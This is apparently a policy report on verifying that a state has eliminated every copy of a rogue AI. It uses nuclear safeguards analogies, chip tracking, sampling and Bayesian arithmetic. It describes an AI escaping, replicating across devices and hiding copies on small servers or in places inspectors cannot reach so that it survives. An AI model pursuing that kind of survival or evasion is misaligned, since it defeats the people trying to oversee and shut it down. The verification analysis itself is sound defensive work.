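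A partial clean-up helps less if the AI kept spares. Suppose the model is split into 50 pieces, each on its own device, and a clean-up has an independent 10% chance of wiping each device. All 50 pieces would survive only about 0.5% of the time, and losing even one would damage the copy. If the AI had put each piece on three devices, at least one copy of every piece would survive about 95% of the time.

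Gruetzemacher also considers sending another AI to hunt for the rogue one, an idea he takes from Vermeer, a researcher at RAND. He warns that the hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. A host state would then release a second powerful AI on its networks to get rid of the first, and the hunter might delete evidence that inspectors need.

In his view, the only sure way to neutralise the threat is to keep some or all of the emergency measures in place indefinitely. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but he thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage has come close to threatening human survival.

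### What to require instead of a promise

A government can truthfully say that it knows of no other copies without having looked for any, so the value of its statement depends on how well it searched. The agreement should therefore require the host state to carry out specific tasks that inspectors can check, in addition to making a declaration.

A host state could make it a crime to keep a copy of the rogue AI, with an amnesty for anyone who reports one before a deadline. There is a precedent in Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires every state to adopt and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. The state could also order companies to search the storage they control and to preserve their records. Each ministry and service should sign its own declaration of which systems it searched, how, and who did the work. Inspectors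 could then compare the declarations, and a ministry that hid something could not avoid responsibility by pointing to a statement from the head of government.

Inspectors could also test the search, as airport authorities test screeners with dummy weapons. With the agreement of a few senior officials, they would place harmless files with known hashes on government systems and count how many the searchers reported. If the searchers found all 50, inspectors could be 95% confident that the search would find at least 94% of similar files. If the searchers found only 30, they would have to search again. The planted files would resemble forgotten copies more than deliberately hidden ones, so a good result would be only weak evidence that the searchers could find copies hidden by a disloyal intelligence service or by the AI itself.

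The state can reduce the number of places a hidden copy could be stored by replacing every drive in the building where the AI ran and in the offices of everyone who had access to it. Inspectors could then shred the old drives, of which there might be a few thousand. Replacing every phone and household device in the country would be impossible, and searching them all would amount to mass surveillance of people who had nothing to do with the AI.

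## Detecting a copy once it runs

To make a stored copy do anything, someone has to load it onto processors, which draw power, give off heat and usually connect to a network. Inspectors have some chance of noticing these signs, depending on the scale of the operation. Researchers have designed most detection methods to catch thousands of processors working together for months, but one copy of a rogue AI could run on a single server.

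### What one copy needs

Large models usually run on accelerators, processors specialised for the arithmetic that AI requires. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report on preventing the theft of weights, describes the files of leading models as terabyte-scale. A terabyte fits in one standard server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 accelerators, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each:

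8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

The remaining 128 gigabytes can hold the text the model is working on. The server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Over a year it would use about as much electricity as 30 British homes, but a large supermarket can use ten times that, so the electricity company would have no reason to investigate. A holder could also rent the server in another country, which would cost about $210,000 a year at $3 an hour for each accelerator.

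Newer chips make a copy easier to hide. Four of NVIDIA's B300s, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the same model. They would take up half of a server that draws about 14 kilowatts, so one copy would use about 7 kilowatts. With the older H100, which has 80 gigabytes, a copy at one byte per parameter would need two servers and about 20 kilowatts.

A copy may not need accelerators at all. To produce each token, a processor has to read weights from memory, which limits the speed of a single conversation:

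tokens per second = memory speed ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Eight H200s can read about 38 terabytes a second from memory, so a model that used its whole terabyte of weights for every token could write at most 38 tokens a second in each conversation. One pass through the weights can serve many conversations at once, so the server could run dozens of agents in parallel. An ordinary server without accelerators reads perhaps 500 gigabytes a second and would need two seconds per token. But many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters, and at one byte each, an ordinary server with enough memory could in theory produce about 15 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Real speeds are lower, but someone willing to accept slow output could run a copy on a machine that no register of AI chips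 would list.

### The size at which a site becomes visible

Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 10,000 would draw about 13. Running them would take a large building, a substantial grid connection or a private power plant, and enough cooling equipment to remove the heat. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world had a capacity above 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to examine one by one.

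Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also use a 10-megawatt threshold. They judge that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centres above it, which analysts recognise mainly by their cooling equipment. The method might fail for smaller data centres, because they look more like ordinary buildings and there are far more ordinary buildings to check.

At that ten-megawatt limit, a site could power about 960 servers with eight accelerators each, or somewhat fewer after allowing for cooling. A state could therefore run hundreds of copies of a rogue AI at one site without an analyst noticing anything in satellite images, and it could have several such sites.

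### Six layers of verification

The fullest framework for checking how a country uses its AI chips comes from a working paper published by RAND, an American research organisation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from declarations, in which the owners of large groups of chips report what they own and what they do with them. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

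- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The declared data centres are doing no other large-scale work.
- No large data centre, or large scattered collection of chips, is missing from the declarations.

If all four hold, every large-scale use of AI chips complies with the agreement. A cheater would target whichever check is easiest to evade, so Baker and colleagues treat the system as only as strong as its weakest part.

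A host state that had promised to destroy a rogue AI would declare no use of it, so inspectors checking declared work would have little to examine. Verification would depend almost entirely on finding undeclared work, in a known data centre or elsewhere.

The framework has six layers, each of which could in principle support all four checks. The last column of the table gives Baker and colleagues' judgement of whether each layer might work for small deployments.

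| Layer | How it works | Weak point | Small deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Each chip runs only approved system software and signs records of its work | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features | Might work |
| Network taps | Devices outside the chips record samples of the data passing between them, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned networking hardware | Might work |
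| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals, and inspectors check that declared work accounts for them | Measurements have a margin of error | Unlikely to work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | A state can limit the work to a few loyal people | Unlikely to work |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Staff may lie convincingly | Unlikely to work |
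| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other governments cannot easily check the findings | Unlikely to work |

The sensors could miss a copy running on a single server. If they measured the computing in a data centre of 100,000 accelerators to within 1%, they could be off by 1,000 accelerators, enough for 125 servers. One server would account for less than 0.01% of the total. The three layers that depend on people have a similar weakness. The paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 model names 287 contributors, any of whom might talk, but two or three people could run one server.

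Taps between servers would also miss a small copy, because a model that fits inside one server sends nothing to the others while it runs. Inspectors would need to tap the server's connection to the outside world or the links between its accelerators. Accelerator makers keep the designs of those links secret and often build them into the same package as the chip.

For a copy in an unknown place, the most useful idea in the framework is a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a signed authorisation. Inspectors would not have to find the chip, because without authorisation it would stop working wherever it was. Unlike tying the weights to particular chips, this would stop any model from running on the chip, including one whose weights had leaked as an ordinary file.

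Chips already in use may lack a secure version of this lock, and adding one to a finished chip is difficult or impossible. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million accelerators, roughly the number of data centre processors of all types that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at the price of an H100. They also cite Intel's report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this type during 2024. A working lock also creates a political risk, because whoever issues the authorisations could switch off another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

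They define large-scale as thousands of advanced chips working for several months, partly because checking smaller systems would mean intruding on ordinary people's computers. They acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous even in a small deployment. Their threshold is sensible for limiting the development of new AI systems, but it doesn't cover a single surviving copy.

### Methods aimed at training runs

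The emphasis on large sites comes from what governments first worried about. Wasil and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, and left the unauthorised use of finished models to later research. Training one of the most powerful models at the time took about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would take a server with eight H200 accelerators about 40 years at its full rated speed. Training such a model in a few months therefore takes thousands of accelerators, but using the finished model takes only one server.

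Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors estimate a site's computing from its electricity use, but they accept that a rough estimate may catch only large violations. Someone could also hide a data centre inside a power plant. A rogue AI would be even easier to hide this way than a training run, since a machine drawing 10 kilowatts could be concealed in almost any workplace.

In a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues made the more demanding assumption that developers could soon train large models across many small data centres, so an agreement would have to cover small sites too. They concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations in data centres but probably could after five years of serious effort. That would require new verification hardware in the data centres and a facility that all parties trust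 to check the results.

One category in Harack and colleagues' report, an agreement to detect and respond to "computational emergencies", comes close to the case of a rogue AI. They judged that states could not verify such an agreement today, and rated verification only a "maybe" even with five years of effort. They also think satellite images and intelligence gathered without a state's cooperation can show its activity in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power, but not the details of what its computers are doing.

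### Auditing a known data centre

A host state might try to run the rogue AI inside a data centre that inspectors already monitor, hidden among legitimate work. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, which also relies on guards and cameras, describes how to catch this kind of cheating in four steps:

1. Network taps compute a hash of everything that enters or leaves the machines, and pass the hashes to the inspectors.
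2. The data centre's owner stores the original data and keeps it secret.
3. The inspectors pick some of the records at random and require the owner to load the originals into a sealed computing room.
4. Computers in the room run the declared model again on the same input and report only whether the result matches.

The owner cannot change a record later, because its hash would no longer match. If a rogue AI had produced an answer that the owner attributed to another model, rerunning that other model would normally give a different answer. Inspectors would not need a fingerprint of the rogue AI, because any model outside the approved list would cause a mismatch.

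Random checks are more likely to catch a hidden copy that is used heavily. If inspectors examined one record in 100,000, a copy that had produced a million records would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of escaping every check, while one that had produced 10,000 records would have about a 90% chance. Inspectors could check more records, but Cankaya expects that they would have to screen millions a day even with sparse sampling.

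Cankaya argues that the inspectors need not catch every attempt. A government that wants to cheat secretly has to succeed every time, and it should give up when

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > expected gain

This argument assumes that a government decides whether to cheat. A rogue AI that had taken over some of the machines, or an official who expected the government to fall, might not care how discovery would harm the state. Cankaya also points out that a failed check does not show whether cheating or faulty equipment caused it. The two sides would have to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, since treating every fault as a violation would quickly wreck the agreement.

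*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) extends the taps to every information-carrying wire between a data centre and the outside world. It adds a gateway to remove hidden signals that later checks of the hashed data could not catch. The aim is to make it infeasible to secretly send out the results of undisclosed work. A rogue AI in such a building might still run, but whoever was hiding it would struggle to get its answers out over the wires. Systems like these are the strongest of the proposals, but they work only at sites that inspectors know about and can guard. Cankaya leaves open how much hidden computing would be enough to matter, and for a rogue AI a single server could be enough.

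### Tracking the chips

Inspectors could also try to trace where each chip went. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an agreement into three tasks: keeping control of chips in monitored sites, making sure new chips go only to such sites, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks.

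New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies make the memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could follow every AI chip from the factory to the data centre and, as a last resort, stop production.

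Chips that have already been sold are hard to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and could name the company that owned 15.7 million of them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. It identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking for the largest sites and relied on public information, so inspectors with legal powers should do better. But even if they located 99.99% of the 20.2 million chips, the missing 2,020 would fill 252 servers.

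Baker and colleagues suggest verifying the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, and perhaps exempting people who use only a few. The exemption would make the system cheaper and less intrusive, but a server with eight accelerators might well be exempt. A random sample is also a poor way to look for eight particular chips. To find a rogue AI, inspectors would want the record of every accelerator in the host state.

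Wasil and colleagues discuss chips that report their own location or the kind of work they are doing. Someone could modify such a chip or fake its location, and older chips would lack these functions. The closest precedent for such chips is a 2021 series of NVIDIA graphics cards that slowed down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. By May 2022 mining software could bypass the limit. A government hiding a rogue AI would have better engineers than the miners and more at stake than their modest profits.

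Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis, but inspectors looking for a rogue AI would have to include them, since a slow copy could run on either.

### Could the authorities find hidden clusters?

In November 2024 METR, an American organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It considered a scenario in which AI agents escape their developer, earn money through crimes such as email fraud, and buy or rent processors to run more copies of themselves. The agents could use shell companies to get past a supplier's identity checks, or buy gaming graphics cards from ordinary shops. METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. It consulted specialists about a network of small "stealth" clusters and concluded that agents that competently used known methods of staying anonymous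 could probably hide most of the clusters from the authorities.

METR's analysis predates the incidents of 2026 and covered an AI that was evading governments and had no protector. A cooperative host state can order cloud companies to identify their customers, compare electricity bills with declared business activity and enter buildings. A host state that is hiding the AI can put the servers in a military base and supply the power and false paperwork itself.

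Research since then has mostly supported METR's view of small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten add that information from public records and people also becomes scarce as sites shrink, because a small site employs few people and attracts little attention. Epoch has run the most successful mapping effort, but it looks for buildings that nobody is trying very hard to hide. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch's researchers combine satellite images with building permits and other local legal documents. Few host states would publish permits for a secret data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents satellite images as one method among several. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing,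 which suggests that such monitoring is not yet routine.

Even very large sites may be hard to find once they are running. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide the equivalent of 100,000 H100s underwater, and finds it feasible but only under demanding conditions. A finished site might never be detected, though maintenance visits might reveal it. Analysts would have a much better chance of finding it during construction, by watching the ships that lay power cables and the few yards that can make the pressure vessels. Underground sites are easier to maintain and may be easier to detect once finished, but their construction is probably easier to hide because a state can pass it off as mining or civil engineering. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts,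 so a state could also power a secret site without drawing on the public grid.

Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a supplement to their six layers because a determined state can evade satellites, but doing so is risky. A state that wanted an underwater data centre might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building them, and someone at the company might talk. A state hiding one copy of a rogue AI could avoid this risk by using a server it already had. Analysts have the best chance of catching a hidden data centre while it is being built, but in this case they would have no construction site or new power line to find.

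### A limit on scale, and a late warning

Inspectors can draw up a material balance for chips, though not for model weights. Suppose a host state with no chip factories has imported 4,000 H200s. Inspectors find 3,900 in place and confirm from serial numbers that the state scrapped another 60. The missing 40 could fill five servers, so the state could still be running five full-size copies of the rogue AI, compared with 500 on all the imported chips. If 100,000 chips were missing, they could fill 12,500 servers. The method is therefore most useful in a state with few accelerators and good import records, and much less useful in China or the United States. The count would miss smuggled chips, ordinary processors and servers rented abroad, so inspectors should treat the result as an estimate of the largest deployment the state could run at high speed within its borders.

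The state could move its known accelerators into a few buildings so that there are fewer sites to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the last resort when monitoring leaves too much doubt. Switching off every accelerator in a small country for a few weeks while inspectors counted them would be expensive but possible. Banks and hospitals would need exemptions, and each exempt machine would need a tap on its network connection.

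Monitoring would help less with timing. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, a period based on how long a state might need to turn the material into bomb parts. A server whose drives read 10 gigabytes a second can load a terabyte of weights in 100 seconds. Inspectors could not check that often, so they would be trying to detect a copy that had already started to run.

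If the copy was in a monitored building, random audits might expose it after days or weeks of heavy use. Elsewhere, the first sign might be something the copy did. Hugging Face noticed its attackers, and the owners of Amap could see unusual requests to their service. Baker and colleagues suggest that public information could reveal a forbidden AI through its economic, scientific or military effects, but they add that these may not show until the AI has already done harm. Investigators would then have to trace the activity through rented servers and false identities, and might reach a cloud company in a third country rather than the host state. A copy that only wrote software for the state's armed forces, on machines with no outside connection, might leave them nothing to trace.

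## Working out how much doubt remains

Inspectors might watch a host state erase every declared copy, search for others, monitor the country's processors for months and find nothing more. Kachoyan (2024), in an article about searches in general, asks what such a result means when the searchers' equipment is imperfect: "Is there really nothing there?" The IAEA had this problem in Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, the agency reported in February 1999 that it had no indications that meaningful amounts of weapon-usable material remained in the country, but that it could not be absolutely certain because Iraq might have hidden some.

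Probability theory can turn that kind of caution into a figure for how much doubt remains. Nobody has measured how often a search finds a hidden copy of an AI, so the percentages for weights in the calculations below are invented for illustration.

### One copy is a significant quantity

The IAEA plans its inspections around bomb-sized amounts of nuclear material, which it calls "significant quantities", and does not try to account for every gram. The thresholds are 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which needs more work before it can be used in a bomb, the threshold is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts allow for material lost in manufacturing. An IAEA advisory group proposed numerical inspection goals as provisional guidelines in 1977, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy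 of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, and the agency later put them in its glossary.

The threshold lets inspectors tolerate small losses. A plant that processes tonnes of powder can never account for all of it exactly, because every measurement has an error. If a kilogram of plutonium seems to be missing, nobody can make a bomb from that kilogram alone, but inspectors still have to watch for a state that takes a little at a time until it has enough.

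One copy of the weights is the significant quantity, because its holder can make more. Someone could also collect a copy piece by piece, so inspectors could not ignore a missing fragment.

People checking a state's claims can raise a false alarm, as the United States and its allies did over Iraq, or miss something that is there, as inspectors did with Libya's mustard shells. When the IAEA checks material accounts, it generally sets the chance of a false alarm at about 1%. It calls the chance of a miss β.

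### How many drives to examine

Inspectors who cannot examine everything take a random sample. The IAEA's glossary gives a formula for the number of items they need to check:

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/D))

- n is the number of items to check, rounded up.
- N is the number of items in the group.
- β is the chance of a miss that the inspectors will accept.
- D is the smallest number of falsified items that would yield a significant quantity.

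Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A thief would have to empty at least four cans to get 8 kilograms, so D is 4. For a 90% chance of checking at least one of the four, inspectors need to examine 438 cans.

Suppose that a host state surrenders 1,000 drives and says they are all blank. If ten of them hold copies of the rogue AI, inspectors need to examine about 259 drives for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one drive holds a copy, they need to examine 950. The formula is approximate, but Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation reduces the sample by at most three in any case relevant to the IAEA. With ten copies among 1,000 drives, it reduces the sample by one.

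Inspectors should plan for a state that hides a copy on a single drive. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* that the IAEA assumes a thief will choose the plan least likely to be detected, and reports the chance of detecting that plan. Their example is an invented but realistic enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders of uranium in three groups. The thief's best plan is to take almost everything from one cylinder of enriched uranium and make up the rest from the depleted uranium, which inspectors check less thoroughly. Inspectors would have only an 11.2% chance of detecting this.

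The same reasoning applies when inspectors divide their attention between buildings. If they examine 95% of the drives in data centres but only 10% of those in offices, a state that knows this will keep its copy in an office, and the chance of finding it will be 10%.

Inspectors also have to recognise a copy when they examine it. If encryption or a disguised format would fool them one time in five, checking all 1,000 drives gives only an 80% chance of finding a copy when just one exists. Since they have no more drives to check, they would have to improve the test to raise that chance.

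Kim and Ham (2018), in *Exploring Possibilities*, applied similar arithmetic to North Korea, assuming that inspectors visiting a site with a violation would recognise it 90% of the time. At the Yongbyon nuclear complex, which has about 400 buildings, inspectors would need to visit 164 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one violation if five buildings contained one. If North Korea had hidden weapons in ten of an estimated 14,000 underground facilities, inspectors would need to visit about 3,206 for the same chance. If it had used only one facility, they would need to visit all 14,000.

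Kim and Ham's calculation leaves out any site that inspectors do not know about or that North Korea refuses to open. The drive calculation has the same gap, because it covers only the 1,000 drives that the state surrendered.

The IAEA often accepts a much lower chance of detection than 95%. Its standard levels for sampling are 20%, 50% and 90%. Even a 20% risk of detection might deter a government that would suffer badly if caught, but deterrence does not help with a backup that everyone has forgotten.

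### What a clean search is worth

The sampling formula gives the chance that inspectors would find a copy if the state had one. Governments want to know how likely it is that the state has one, given that the inspectors found nothing. Bayes' rule connects the two. The CIA's *Theorem for Prediction*, a paper on intelligence analysis, writes it in terms of odds:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

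The prior odds are the odds, before the new evidence, that the state has a copy. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the state has a copy, divided by its probability if the state has none.

Suppose a government starts with a 30% belief that the host state has hidden a copy, which is odds of 3 to 7. Each search would find the copy half the time. A clean result therefore has a probability of one half if there is a copy and, ignoring false alarms, is certain if there is none. The likelihood ratio is one half. After three independent clean searches:

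3/7 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/56

Odds of 3 to 56 are a probability of about 5%.

This result holds only if the searches can reach every possible hiding place. Suppose instead that they can't reach 40% of those places, such as private houses or military bases that the state will not open.

| Clean searches | Doubt if searches can reach every hiding place | Doubt if 40% of hiding places are out of reach |
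|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 23% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 5% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 15% |

In the last column, no number of searches brings the doubt below

(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = 14.6%

Reducing the share of unreachable places from 40% to 10% would lower that limit to about 4%. So after the first few searches, inspectors would gain more from access to a new kind of place than from searching the same places again.

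The unreachable share could be large. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged that satellites and other technical means would probably not detect a secret store of nuclear weapons or material. Shielding easily blocks the radiation, and detectors can pick up even unshielded material only within about 100 metres. The Academies considered information from people the surest way to find such a store, and it is probably also the surest way to find a stored copy of an AI.

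The searches also have to be independent. If three teams use the same software and all miss the same encrypted files, their three clean results count as only one, and the doubt stays at 18%. An interview, a review of foreign network logs and a scan of drives are more likely to fail for different reasons. But a well-organised state could defeat all three by keeping the copy on a machine with no network connection and telling only one loyal official.

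A match would change the odds far more than a clean search. If a scan finds a copy half the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a match is 50. A government that saw a 30% chance that a copy remained would raise its estimate to about 96% after a match. One that started at 5% would reach only 72%, so inspectors should confirm a match with a second method before anyone accuses a state whose account had seemed credible.

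### Several copies and several states

Suppose the state has hidden five copies, and inspectors have an independent 50% chance of finding each one:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%

chance of finding all five = 0.5⁵ = 3%

If there were many hidden copies, inspectors would almost certainly discover that the state had cheated, but would almost certainly fail to get rid of the AI. Whoever hides the copies therefore has to choose between avoiding discovery and keeping the AI alive. A government that mainly wants to avoid being caught should keep one copy, while a rogue AI that mainly wants to survive should make as many as it can. Kim and Ham describe a similar choice for North Korea, where storing weapons in few places would make discovery less likely and using many would make losing them all less likely.

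A clean search is better evidence against many copies than against one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that the state has no copies, a 15% chance that it has one, and a 15% chance that it has five. After one clean search, the chance of five copies falls to 0.6%, while the chance of one is still almost 10%.

If the search does find something, inspectors have to estimate what they missed. A rough estimate is:

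total copies ≈ copies found ÷ chance of finding each

If each copy had a 50% chance of being found, finding two suggests that there were four in total and that two are still missing. Two teams searching separately could estimate the total without knowing that chance in advance. If each team finds four copies and two of these are the same, each team has found half of the other's copies, which suggests that each finds about half of all the copies that exist. The total would then be about eight, and since the teams have found six between them, about two remain. This method will underestimate the total if some copies are in places that neither team can reach.

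The AI may also have spread to several countries. If inspectors have reduced the doubt to 5% in each of 20 states, and the states are independent of one another:

chance that a copy survives somewhere = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Bringing the worldwide figure down to 5% would require reducing the doubt in each state to about 0.26%. If the prior probability that a state still has a copy is 30%, and each search finds an existing copy half the time, that would take eight clean searches per state instead of three, provided the searches could reach every hiding place.

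The 20 states might not be independent, because one group of thieves may have decided whether to send the file to all of them or none. In that case, the 64% would be too high. The chance that there are copies in states nobody has thought to inspect would push the true figure up.

The doubt will usually vary between states. If the chance that a copy survives is 1% in each of 19 states and 40% in another, the chance that one survives somewhere is about 50%, and nearly all the benefit of further inspection lies in that last state. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources (2011)* uses game theory to work out how an inspectorate should divide its resources among states. It treats deterring violations as the main purpose of routine inspections. Deterrence might require a different division from one based on doubt alone, because a state that inspectors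 neglect has less reason to comply.

### Where a prior could come from

The 30% is the least certain number in these examples. Governments would start with different figures, partly because they trust the host state to different degrees. Carlson, writing about nuclear disarmament, says each state has to judge for itself how much confidence is enough. He expects each to weigh the verification system, its own intelligence, the openness of other states and its trust in them. The Stimson Center's *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* (2010) likewise calls the standards for verification political judgements, because some ambiguity nearly always remains.

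Some of the evidence for the prior probability that copies remain would come from the case itself. If the developer's logs show three transfers to the host state and the state has admitted to one, the prior should be high. It should be lower if the state reported the AI before anyone asked. Analysts could each write down a figure before seeing anyone else's, which would at least show how widely they disagreed.

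Counting how often states have kept something they promised to give up would be better, but there are too few cases. If an analyst took Libya, Iraq, South Africa, Switzerland and the laboratories that held smallpox, and judged two of the five to be failures, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying failure rate would run from about 5% to 85%, which is hardly better than having no data.

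The analyst would also struggle to classify the cases. Iraq was hiding a great deal in the spring of 1991 and almost nothing in 2003. South Africa gave up its bombs, but papers from its chemical and biological programme survived. Swiss officials had forgotten their binders, not hidden them.

The sample is also biased in both directions. A hidden stock that nobody finds is counted as an honest declaration, as Libya's chemical declaration would have been until 2011, while historians write mostly about the countries that caused trouble. *Inspector Leadership*, a textbook chapter on the mathematics of verification, points out that the inspected party behaves legally in the vast majority of cases, and argues that this should influence the inspector. Most of those cases are presumably routine, though, and a state accused of harbouring a rogue AI is not a typical case.

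Inspectors can avoid choosing a prior by reporting the strength of their searches instead. Three independent clean searches, each with a 50% chance of finding a surviving copy, divide the odds that one exists by eight, whatever the prior. A government that began at a 5% probability would end at 0.7%, one that began at 30% at 5%, and one that began at 80% at 33%. If 40% of hiding places were out of reach, the government that began at 80% could never get below about 62%, however many clean searches inspectors made.

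This shows what the governments disagree about, but it relies on a good estimate of how often a search succeeds. The test with planted files could provide that estimate for forgotten copies, but probably not for copies someone is deliberately hiding.

### A state that expects the search

The calculation above uses Bayes' rule and assumes that a hidden copy is equally likely to be anywhere, but a state that wants to keep its copy will think about where inspectors are going to look. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation that they may have an interest in breaking. The aim is to find the best inspection scheme, ideally one that leads the other side to obey. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes these games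 as an extension of ordinary statistical testing, in which the thing being measured does not try to fool the person measuring it.

Inspectors can publish how many drives they will examine, but they have to choose which ones at random, after the drives are in their custody. If the state can predict which 950 of its 1,000 drives they will examine, it will put the copy on one of the other 50, and the chance of detection falls from 95% to zero.

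The 14.6% limit assumes that 40% of hiding places are unreachable and that the copy is equally likely to be in any of them. A state that knew which places were unreachable and wanted to keep a copy would hide it in one of those. Every search would then come back clean whether or not there was a copy, and the doubt would remain at 30%. If the government thought that a surviving copy was equally likely to be a forgotten one, which could be anywhere, or one the state had hidden in this way, the limit would be about 23%.

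Clean searches are much stronger evidence that no forgotten copies remain than that no carefully hidden ones do. This may be too pessimistic about hidden copies, because the safest place to hide a copy can be an awkward place to use it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a cheating state might accept a greater risk of being caught if the safest route was too costly.

Other inspection games deal with timing, which matters more for a running copy than for a stored one. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover. The inspector catches a violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens, and the inspected party can count the visits. Inspectors would face a similar problem if a state ran its hidden copy for a few days and then shut it down.

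Suppose an inspector can make three inspections in a year, and a state plans to run the copy in one of the 12 months. If the penalty for being caught is as large as the benefit of success, the inspector should inspect in the first month with a probability of 22%, according to von Stengel's formulas. Even against the best schedule, the state can expect to gain about 55% of the benefit. If the penalty is nine times the benefit, the expected gain falls to about 7%. A heavier penalty can therefore make up for having few inspections, if the state believes that other governments will impose it.

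An inspector also does better by announcing the probabilities in advance and using a random device, which the state can check, to determine each month whether to inspect. The state then knows how likely an inspection is but not whether one will happen. In von Stengel's model, the state's best response is to behave legally as long as the inspector has any inspections left, and to break the rules at every opportunity once there are none. Governments that fixed the number of inspections, or announced which one would be the last, would tell the host state when it could safely run the copy.

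## Deciding whether the state has complied: lessons from Syria and Iran

Inspectors can report what they checked, what they found and how likely they think it is that a copy survives. Governments then have to decide whether to lift pressure on the host state. They might clear a state that still has a copy, or punish one that has destroyed every copy.

Governments have misjudged in both directions whether a state had given up its weapons. In 2003 a coalition invaded Iraq, which had destroyed almost all of its banned weapons twelve years earlier. In July 2014 John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, said that an agreement had removed all of Syria's chemical weapons. UN-backed investigators later blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun.

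### Weighing the two mistakes

A government that wants to minimise the expected harm should keep up the pressure when

p × C > (1 − p) × W

- p is the residual doubt.
- C is the harm from clearing a state that still has a copy.
- W is the harm from punishing a state that has none.

If C is nine times as large as W, the government should keep up the pressure whenever the doubt is above 10%. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%.

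The rule assumes that pressure would prevent the harm. If sanctions would lead the state to give up a hidden copy only one time in five, the benefit of keeping them falls to a fifth, and the threshold rises from 10% to about 36%. The benefit may be close to zero for a forgotten copy, because a state cannot surrender a copy it does not know about.

Governments would also bear different shares of each harm. In the 1990s, sanctions cost China, France and Russia trade with Iraq, and they worried about the reported suffering of Iraqi civilians. According to the Arms Control Association, their support for enforcement faded while the United States and Britain insisted that Iraq had not met its obligations. With a rogue AI, a country whose hospitals it had attacked would fear a surviving copy most, while the host state's main trading partners would notice the cost of sanctions first.

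### Syria's declaration

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. The United States threatened airstrikes, and President Bashar al-Assad agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The OPCW and the UN ran a joint mission to remove them, and the last declared chemicals left by ship on 23 June 2014. The following month Kerry claimed more than the OPCW could, because inspectors had confirmed only that the chemicals Syria declared had been removed.

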